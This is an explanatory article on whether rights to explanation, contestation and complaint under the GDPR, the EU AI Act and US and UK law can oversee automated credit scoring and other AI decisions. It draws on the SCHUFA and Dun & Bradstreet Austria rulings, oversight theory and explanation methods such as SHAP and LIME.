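# Can Individual Rights and Complaints Provide Real Oversight of AI Systems?

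## What would it take for a complaint to oversee an AI system?

Many laws give people affected by AI systems rights, such as the right to ask for an explanation, contest a decision, complain to a regulator or go to court. These rights can settle a grievance, but it is less obvious that they provide oversight, which means finding, correcting and deterring faults in how a system behaves, for everyone it affects. Most of the evidence comes from Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has been in force since May 2018.

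### One refused loan

Suppose a woman in Germany applies for a loan and her bank turns her down. The rejection letter mentions little besides her creditworthiness. The bank had bought her score from a credit bureau, which collects records of people's debts and payments and uses software to estimate how likely each person is to repay.

Before a person refused a loan can do anything about the software, she has to learn that it played a part. The refusal letter looks the same whether the bank's staff simply followed the software's score or a loan officer weighed the score against other things. Only in the first case was the refusal an automated decision, meaning one that software makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement.

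Next she can ask for reasons. Under the GDPR she would send an access request, a demand to see the data an organisation holds on her and, for an automated decision, the logic involved. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here the bank is the controller for her application, and the bureau is the controller for her credit file.

Getting a useful answer can take years of litigation. Four people asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, for more detail about how it had calculated their scores, and their cases went up to the Federal Court of Justice. On 21 October 2026, that court set aside the earlier judgments and sent all four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that SCHUFA owes no extra information for now, although the court also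 strengthened consumers' position on proof. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the main unresolved question is whether the company that received the score relied decisively on it. The answer depends on a bank's internal process, which the applicant can't observe.

Suppose she does get an answer and thinks the decision is wrong. She can contest it by asking for a review and, if the decision was wrong, a reversal. She can also complain to a data protection authority, the independent national regulator that handles GDPR complaints and can order changes and impose fines. *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Complaining is free, and she can do it where she lives, where she works or where the alleged breach took place. The authority must look into the matter "to the extent appropriate", and if three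 months pass without news of progress or an outcome, she can take the authority to court. She can also sue the bank or the bureau directly, without going to the regulator, or ask a non-profit organisation to act for her.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems and general-purpose models, distinguishes the provider, which built a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that runs AI scoring software on its own customers is both a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, delayed some of those stages. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. The rules for those uses now apply from 2 December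 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Winning the case and fixing the system

Suppose the bank reviews the woman's case, finds the score wrong and grants the loan. Whether this helps anyone else depends on the fault. If the bureau confused her file with that of someone with the same name, correcting it may fix most of the problem, though a bureau that mixes up one pair of names has probably mixed up others. But if the scoring model marks down everyone who moved house in the past year, on poor evidence, she can get her loan while the model goes on marking down the others who moved. The bank may even find it cheaper to make exceptions for the few who complain than to replace the model.

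So a complaint can get a decision corrected, and it can also show someone with power over the system that the system is faulty. Political scientists have studied the second function for decades in a setting unrelated to software.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can control the federal agencies to which it delegates much of its power. In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer looks for misconduct. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for affected people to report trouble. A regulator uses the first method when it inspects a bank's scoring model, and the second when it relies on refused applicants to complain.

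McCubbins returned to the subject in *Abdication or Delegation?* and argued that waiting for alarms is often the better method, even though it can look like neglect. Legislators don't spend time searching for problems. They know that a problem matters to somebody because somebody reported it, and they can take credit for fixing it. He also thought alarms were more likely to secure compliance, because they bring rewards and sanctions aimed at the particular misconduct.

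The possibility of a complaint can also deter bad behavior. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) stress that an official who expects an alarm may behave well enough that no one has cause to raise it, and that the warning requires almost none of the overseer's resources. By the same argument, a bank might test its model before using it because it could face a well-founded complaint. A low number of complaints could therefore mean that deterrence is working, or equally that people have no way to complain.

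The argument depends on conditions that Congress had largely met. American agencies must announce that they are considering a new policy, take comments, deal openly with the evidence and keep a record. McCubbins counts these duties among the reasons alarms work, because they let interested groups find out what an agency is doing in time to object. Those groups also tend to have staff and lawyers, while a loan applicant has only a letter.

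He also acknowledges that the method serves legislators' interests. They risk little when some groups fail to take part, he notes, because groups that stay silent are also less likely to punish them in elections. That makes fire alarms attractive to politicians, but the lack of participation is a serious defect for oversight in the sense used here, since the people who stay silent are among those the system affects.

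Complaints are also biased, because people rarely report errors in their favor. Cameron and Gordon borrow an example from the economist Canice Prendergast's work on bureaucracies, in which students complain when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the mark is too high. Clients of an agency behave the same way. A model that wrongly refuses loans will produce some complaints, but one that wrongly grants loans people cannot repay will produce hardly any at the time. A regulator who relied on complaints would therefore see mostly the wrongful refusals.

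The law also limits who can complain. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the heads of the national authorities, has taken the view in internal guidance that a complaint must concern the complainant's own data. The Board calls a report from anyone else a "tip", according to González Fuster and colleagues. A bank employee who notices the penalty for moving house but has never applied for a loan there can send only a tip. The person best placed to see the pattern may therefore lack a complainant's right to an outcome.

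The regulator may learn very little even from a complaint that reaches it. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this problem with an overseer who must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing exactly what it would do. The overseer can spend resources to find out, or can listen to an informed third party who may have reasons to mislead. The overseer learns by revising beliefs according to Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the overseer cannot learn enough to tell good conduct from bad, the power to punish is useless.

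Some invented numbers show what this means for a regulator. Suppose one scoring system in ten has a serious fault. In a given year 80 percent of the faulty systems draw at least one complaint, but so do 60 percent of the sound ones, because sound systems refuse people as well. The chance that a system is faulty, given a complaint, is then

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13,

barely above the 10 percent the regulator started with. Now count only complaints that come with documents pointing to a specific error, and suppose that 40 percent of faulty systems and 2 percent of sound ones draw such a complaint. The same calculation gives about 0.69. There are fewer complaints of this kind, and each is worth far more. That is a reason to care whether a complainant can get evidence, quite apart from fairness to her.

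### Naming, blaming, claiming

Fire alarm theory starts with someone who has already noticed a problem. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) starts earlier, with injuries that no one has yet recognised as injuries, and divides the development of a dispute into three steps.

Naming happens when a person tells herself that an experience has harmed her. Shipyard workers, for example, took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Their lung disease, asbestosis, became grounds for compensation only once they stopped taking this for granted. Blaming follows when the person believes that someone else is at fault and that something could be done about it. Claiming means taking the grievance to whoever is responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, or stalls so long that the claimant takes it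 as a refusal, there is a dispute.

Only a small fraction of injuries lead to a complaint to the organisation responsible, and Felstiner and colleagues hold that most drop out early. People do not perceive the harm, or perceive it but blame no one, or complain only to their friends. This work drew on surveys of consumers and of legal needs from the 1970s, so it cannot supply a rate for AI decisions. But the reasons it gives for the early losses still apply, and some look worse for software. A refused applicant knows that she has no loan but not that a different model would have approved her, so she may never see the refusal as an injury. People who blame themselves are also less likely to voice a grievance, according to Felstiner and colleagues, and a letter about creditworthiness can easily lead her to blame her own finances.

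Reforms such as simpler complaint forms, lower court fees and legal aid help at the last stage. Felstiner and colleagues argue that if education and money already influence who gets through the earlier stages, such measures mostly add to the advantages of people who were going to complain anyway. A regulator that improved its complaint form might therefore receive more complaints, but from much the same sort of people.

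Claims also change as they pass through institutions. Some victims of a defective product want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product. Courts award money for most accidental injuries, so a demand for safety becomes a payment to one person, minus the lawyer's fee. A private claim can also become a shared one. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman in Chicago who won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Her lawsuit had turned a common grievance into a private one, but after she described it on television, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories.

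### Four tests

Put together, the two theories suggest four things to ask of any right or complaint procedure.

1. Does the affected person know? She has to know that a system played a part in the decision, and that it may have wronged her.
2. Can they get evidence? It has to be good enough to persuade a reviewer, a regulator or a judge.
3. Does someone correct the wrong decision? An apology, or a better explanation of the same refusal, does not count.
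4. Does the correction change the system for others? This includes changes that an organisation makes because it expects complaints.

A procedure that passes the first three tests gives justice to the people who use it, but oversight also requires the fourth. The fourth test also changes how much a low complaint rate matters. If only one wronged person in a thousand complains effectively, the other 999 get no correction of their own, which is a poor result for individual justice. But a procedure that passes the fourth test needs only one effective complaint to provide oversight. When a fault affects *n* people and each has an independent chance *p* of complaining effectively, the chance of at least one effective complaint is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is more than 99 percent when 5,000 people are affected and under 10 percent when 100 are. If no individual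 could notice the harm, *p* is zero, and so is the chance of an effective complaint, however many people are affected.

By this reasoning, individual rights could oversee large systems with common faults quite well, even if hardly anyone used them, but only if a single valid complaint led to a repair for everybody. One way to check for such a repair is to see whether the same fault comes back. Feinstein offers some encouragement in *Congress in the Administrative State*, arguing that congressional oversight has a significant effect on how American agencies behave. But Congress controls the agencies' budgets, and no data protection authority has that power over a bank, so we need separate evidence that complaints about software lead to repairs.

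The SCHUFA cases show how hard it can be to tell whether the fourth test is met. The four plaintiffs knew about their scores and were still fighting over evidence when the court ruled in October. By then SCHUFA was already rebuilding the model they wanted explained, which is why the rulings attracted little notice, according to Hubrig (2026) in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"). The rulings cannot have started that change, though earlier lawsuits and publicity may have contributed. Hubrig thinks the rulings still matter because they set the terms for whatever model comes next. But if people can demand the details only after a company has relied decisively on a score, they cannot use that right to find a fault before someone is denied a loan.

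## Which rights do people have against AI decisions, and when do they apply?

The GDPR covers almost any organisation's use of personal data, whatever the technology, so most of its rights don't depend on whether a bank used AI. Eight of its articles matter to someone like the refused loan applicant. In the table, a processor is a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, such as a cloud host.

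| GDPR article | Who can use it | Against whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Anyone who gives their data to a controller | The controller | A notice at the time of collection, which must mention any automated decisions and the logic involved |
| 14 | Anyone whose data a controller gets from elsewhere | The controller | Much the same notice, normally within a month |
| 15 | Anyone, on request | The controller | A copy of their data and, for automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences |
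| 22 | Anyone facing an automated decision with serious effects | The controller | Freedom from such decisions, with exceptions, and usually a human review where an exception applies |
| 77 | Anyone who thinks the use of their data breaks the GDPR | A controller or processor, through the data protection authority | An investigation and an answer |
| 78 | Anyone whom an authority's binding decision affects, or whose complaint it neglects | The authority | A court's review |
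| 79 | Anyone who thinks unlawful use of their data has infringed their rights | A controller or processor | A court order |
| 82 | Anyone who has suffered damage from a breach | A controller or processor | Compensation |

Articles 13 and 14 do little for someone a bank has just turned down. The notice they require is usually in a privacy policy that she accepted weeks earlier, and the bank doesn't have to repeat it in the refusal letter. An access request under Article 15 is more useful because she can make it after the refusal. The bank has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. It can charge a fee or refuse only if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", grounds that EU governments now want to widen.

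The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive adds a rule for lending. A lender that rejects someone after automated processing must tell them so and explain how to get a human assessment. National laws were due to apply this rule from 20 November 2026. It largely meets the first of the four tests, whether the affected person knows, but it doesn't cover people whom software turns down for jobs or benefits.

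The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR requires actual damage, not just a breach. It also held that the damage can be emotional and doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The Court treats compensation as making up for a loss rather than as a punishment, so the total a bank pays in compensation for a breach depends on how many people sue.

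### How two phrases narrow Article 22

Article 22 is the only one of the eight written specifically for automated decisions. It applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Both conditions exclude many uses of AI.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a loan decision falls outside it if an officer considers the score along with the rest of the application and could overrule it. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token signature doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must look at all the relevant data. It can be hard to tell from an officer's record whether this is happening, since one who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may be careful or may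 hardly be looking at the files.

"Similarly significantly" excludes smaller effects. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions that qualify: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Under the 2018 guidelines, most targeted advertising does not qualify, but it might if a company kept showing ads for high-interest loans to people already in financial trouble. Effects are assessed for one person at a time, so a system can slightly harm millions of people without making a single decision that qualifies.

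A decision that meets both conditions may still be lawful. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. In practice, the article therefore works more as a right to have someone review an automated decision than as a way to avoid one. It doesn't require the reviewer to examine the model.

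### The SCHUFA ruling

Credit scoring raises a further difficulty, because one company often calculates the score and another decides whether to lend. After a lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The lender couldn't have told her much either, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which declined to act against SCHUFA, so she took the authority to court.

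The German court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that software had done the calculating. The German court had found that a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases, and the judges accepted that this made the score significant for the applicant. They were also worried that if only the lender's final step counted, the bureau would not have to explain the score and the lender would not be able to.

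In the same judgment, the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This settled an argument among lawyers, some of whom had thought that the wording, a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, meant the article applied only to people who objected. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes the current law as a general ban with listed exceptions.

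OQ's complaint therefore changed the legal position of everyone a European credit bureau scores, a wider effect than most complaints could have. But the judgment came more than three years after the authority's refusal, and it didn't decide whether her score was right. It also made Article 22's protection depend on how lenders use the score. If a lender weighs the score against payslips and an interview, Article 22 may no longer apply, which is why the German cases of October 2026 depended on how decisively the recipients had relied on the score. For scores that Article 22 does cover, the Court's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria sets out what an explanation must contain.

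### Explanations and complaints under the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. Article 86 applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision need not be based solely on that output, so a loan officer's involvement doesn't remove the right. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

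The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III:

- biometric identification and related uses
- education, such as admissions and exam grading
- hiring, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance
- policing
- migration, asylum and border control
- the courts and elections.

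Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, but Article 86 excludes it. The annex does not cover an online shop that uses AI to close a customer's account.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). A person facing a fully automated decision would normally use Article 15 of the GDPR, so Article 86 matters mainly where a human has approved the decision.

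Simona Demkova, a legal scholar at Leiden University, doubts that an explanation under Article 86 would tell people much. Her example in MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* is an immigration officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's travel screening system. The officer could explain that the search produced a match and that a human had checked it. Demkova thinks this would most likely satisfy Article 86, though it would not tell the traveller whether the match came from discriminatory profiling. The officer doesn't know that either. The provider does, but Article 86 gives the traveller no claim against the provider. Demkova wants courts to read the article as obliging deployers to consult providers before they answer. This is a reasonable reading of "meaningful", but the text does not explicitly require it.

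Article 86 also gives only a right to an explanation. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it gives no right to human review or to contest the result, so the applicant would have to use what she learned to challenge the result by another route.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complainant need not be a victim. The bank employee who noticed the penalty for moving house could send only a tip to a data protection authority, but could file a full complaint under Article 85.

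She would get less in return, though. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The Act sets no deadline for a reply and, unlike the GDPR, gives complainants no right to go to court after three months of silence. Demkova regards Article 85 as small consolation for the lack of a proper remedy. The arrangement isn't obviously bad for oversight, because an authority that takes reports from anybody and owes nobody an individual ruling could use its time to look for patterns in them. But if it ignores the reports, a complainant has little means of making it act.

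### Which AI Act dates apply now

The AI omnibus, an amending regulation, delayed the point at which these rights become useful. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and member state governments approved it on 29 June. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay to late technical standards and a shortage of guidance for companies.

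The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with some exceptions. The chapter containing Articles 85 and 86 is not one of them, so both rights have applied since that day. The rules that define high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that build and use them start later, in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

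For 16 months, people have these rights without most of the rules that would make them useful. A loan applicant who complains under Article 85 today can't accuse the bank of breaking the high-risk rules, because those rules don't yet bind it. She also has to find out about the system herself. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them, but it has been postponed too.

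Even the right to explanation in Article 86 is uncertain in the meantime. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules start to apply. An applicant could answer that legislators postponed those rules but deliberately left Article 86 alone. The bank's reading looks stronger, since Article 86 relies on the postponed rules to define "high-risk".

People can already complain about breaches of the rules now in force. These rules include the bans on certain AI practices, which since 2 December 2026 have also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Most of the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. They require, for example, that chatbot users can tell they are dealing with AI and that deepfakes carry a label.

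### Denmark's missing authority

A complaint also needs an authority to receive it. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. A year later, when the transparency duties began, Denmark still had not settled who would supervise those duties, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government's bill lapsed with the general election in March. On 6 August the responsible ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

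Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said companies and public bodies already had to follow the rules, while a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Industry was unhappy too. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said companies can't put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and also need an authority to advise them.

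The gap was narrower for Danes whose own faces appeared in a deepfake. They could still go to the data protection authority, because an image of an identifiable person is personal data, but someone misled by a fake video of a politician could not. Other countries were also late. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having fully notified the European Commission, the EU's executive, of their contact points, and listed Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as waiting on final national decisions.

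### The data omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a separate bill, the data omnibus, that would amend the GDPR. Two parts of it directly concern individual rights.

The first change would reword Article 22. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. It also wanted to settle what "necessary" means in the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. At present, a bank that uses fully automated refusals may have to explain why a human could not have decided. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have decided would no longer count against the bank. Businesses see this as a clarification that would let them offer instant decisions without legal doubt. AK Europa objects that it abandons the general ban on automated decisions. People would keep the right to human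 intervention, so the change would mostly affect how many decisions companies automate.

Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also seem to have had doubts. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the Council's first compromise text had apparently dropped the change to Article 22.

In the second part, the Commission proposed that a controller could refuse, or charge for, an access request from someone who abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal would also lower the controller's burden of proof, requiring only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

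Companies have an understandable concern about requests, which are free to send but can take days of searching to answer. Some people send them to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation, or offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), discusses both tactics. Neither helps correct a faulty system, and both take up time that a company's privacy staff could spend on other requests.

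Critics worry about people who request their data for honest reasons that have little to do with privacy. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted dental records to prepare a malpractice claim could demand a free copy without giving reasons. A purpose test would put requests like these in doubt.

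If the aim is oversight, the critics have the better argument about restricting requests by purpose. People who suspect a system of treating them unfairly usually want evidence for a dispute about a job or a loan, and that evidence makes a complaint informative to a regulator. A rule against demanding money to withdraw a request would stop the profiteers without affecting the drivers. A rule about purposes could block both, and the company that holds the evidence would be the first to judge why someone wants it.

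The June draft extended the same idea of excess to complaints, so that data protection authorities could turn away more of them. Under the draft, repeated requests are not automatically excessive, though they may indicate abusive intent.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists simpler handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests among the changes to the GDPR, but no change to Article 22. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the official announcement does not say how far the power to refuse requests would go. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but not to defend access requests. The German government wanted an assessment of the bill's effects and, Cornelißen reports, stronger protection for trade secrets.

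Some business groups dislike the Council's version because it changes too little. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Sweden's main employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, accuses the Council of retreating from simplification. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council trimmed the legal text and left more for regulators to interpret, even though their strict readings had made reform necessary.

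None of this is law yet. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and only then can negotiations with the Council begin. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Members have since tabled many amendments, including more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online privacy that the privacy group noyb analysed (*Ranking*, 2026).

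### American credit law and the UK's 2025 Act

American credit law is older and in one respect more useful to a refused applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, whether software or a person made the decision. The official sample form lists "length of residence" as a possible reason, so an American in the position of the woman who had recently moved house could learn that the move had counted against her. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute errors, which the bureau must generally investigate within 30 days.

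That right lets her dispute the facts in her file, but not the weight a model gives them. If the bureau has her correct address, she has no error to dispute, and the model will still penalize her for moving.

California's privacy regulator has written broader rules for automated decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and finance. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. People will get a notice beforehand, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Much as under Article 22, they don't cover a decision if a human reviewer understands the output and has the power to change the decision. They add little for borrowers, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal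 financial law covers.

Colorado's 2024 AI act went further on this point, covering any system that was a substantial factor in an important decision. It promised people reasons for a refusal, a chance to correct data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. In 2025, before the act's main duties took effect, the legislature postponed it to allow time to rework it. The 2024 text therefore shows what a state might offer rather than what people in Colorado can claim today.

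The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, organisations can make significant automated decisions more freely unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them challenge the outcome. The duty to inform is an improvement on a privacy policy that few people read. Since June 2026 organisations must also have a procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days. The rules on automated decisions still apply only where there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a British applicant has the same difficulty finding out what the loan officer did.

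### Who is left out

The European rights leave three groups of people with little protection, and a person can belong to more than one.

| Who | Example | Under the GDPR | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People subject to AI advice that a human signs off | A loan officer reviews the software's recommendation and refuses the loan | They can see their data and complain about its use. Article 22 doesn't apply unless the review is a formality or, as in SCHUFA, the score itself counts as the decision. | Article 86 offers an explanation in the listed fields, probably only from December 2027, and no review. |
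| People harmed without a decision about them | A bank's model leads it to close the only branch in a district | They have no decision to contest, and no access right unless the bank holds data on them. | They can complain under Article 85 if someone has broken the Act, but have no right to an explanation. |
| People never told | Software ranks a job applicant too low for any recruiter to open her file | She may have every right in the first table, but nothing prompts her to use them. | Article 26(11) will require the employer to tell her from December 2027. |

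## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

An applicant who knows that software scored her still needs evidence that it scored her wrongly. European law mainly offers her an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in a case about a cheap phone contract.

### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The bureau challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it owed her nothing beyond what it had already sent.

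According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the bureau had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal apparently found that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

CK won in October 2019, when Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the bureau had broken the GDPR. The decision became final, but the bureau sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the bureau had already done enough. CK then challenged the city's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert and in 2022 referred questions to the CJEU. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after her first win, and only told the Vienna court how to interpret the law.

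*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion of an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the CJEU's judges), summarises what the expert wanted CK to receive. The list included her data, the mathematical formula and the value the bureau had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted the bureau to supply at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period, so that CK could check whether the formula she had been given was the one in use.

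### What the Court requires

The CJEU asked for less. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. But a company can't refuse to explain a system because it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

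Leaving out the formula makes sense if the purpose is to inform a layperson, but less so if she needs evidence. An expert with the formula and CK's data could recalculate her score and see whether it matched, but nobody outside the bureau can do that from a plain-language summary. Richard de la Tour agreed that the bureau need not hand over its algorithm, but he wanted CK to be able to verify that the stated method led to the result. The judgment doesn't repeat that test, though it does require the bureau to explain any difference the Vienna court finds between the score it sent her and the one behind the refusal.

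The CJEU ruled that a bureau that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests have to be weighed case by case.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how heavily a bureau weights each piece of data. For oversight, the disclosure to the authority could matter more than the explanation, because an authority that sees the weights in one case learns something about how the bureau scores everyone.

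### One loan, explained three ways

Explanation methods are easier to judge on a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the bank in the earlier example estimates an applicant's chance of repaying, in percent, as

50 + income in thousands of euros − 5 × missed payments − 10 if the applicant moved house in the past year,

and lends when the estimate is above 68. The woman it turned down earns €30,000, has two missed payments on file and moved eight months ago. Her estimate is 50 + 30 − 10 − 10 = 60.

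A counterfactual explanation describes a change to her data, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the result. For example, "You would have got the loan if you had earned €9,000 more", which would have raised her score to 69, is a counterfactual explanation. Having no missed payments or not having moved would also have been enough, since either would have raised it to 70. Which change is smallest depends on how the bank compares euros with missed payments and house moves. The CJEU described this kind of explanation when it suggested showing how different data would have produced a different result.

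Other methods give each feature a weight. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) generates many hypothetical applicants who differ slightly from her, runs them through the model and fits a straight-line formula to the results. Here it would recover the bank's own formula, in which €1,000 of income adds one point, a missed payment removes five and a recent move removes ten. Most real models don't follow a straight-line formula, so the weights LIME finds hold only for people much like her.

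SHAP compares her with a reference group, using a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000 and has one missed payment, and one applicant in five has recently moved. The average estimate is then 83, which is 23 points above hers. SHAP would attribute 10 of those points to her income, 5 to the extra missed payment and 8 to the move.

### A loan next year, or proof of a mistake

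How useful an explanation is to a refused loan applicant depends on what she wants. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know what to change so that she can get a loan later and repay it. Someone contesting the refusal believes she would have repaid this loan, and she needs evidence to overturn the decision. Advice to earn €9,000 more helps with recourse but not with a challenge, because it assumes the refusal was right.

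Their definition of a wrong decision holds the bank to its own standards. Let *x* be the applicant's true features, *p*(*x*) the true probability that someone with those features repays, and *τ* the bank's threshold, here 0.68. The correct decision is

*d*(*x*) = 1 (lend) if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, and 0 (refuse) otherwise.

The bank doesn't know *p*, and its records may contain mistakes. It works with a model's estimate *p̂* and the data on file *x̃*, so its actual decision is

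*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically contestable when the bank misjudges what a loan applicant's features warrant, or *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*). They call it normatively contestable when the bank is wrong about the applicant herself, for example because it refuses her a loan she would have repaid. The second complaint is stronger but usually impossible to prove, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received. The researchers deliberately leave aside whether the bank's standards are fair.

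On these definitions, standard explanations can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant but can't show that the decision about her was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a well-known set of German credit data and let it grow too complex. The tree rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more should help, and two such similar applications surely deserve the same answer. One of the two answers is therefore wrong, but it may be the approval of the larger loan.

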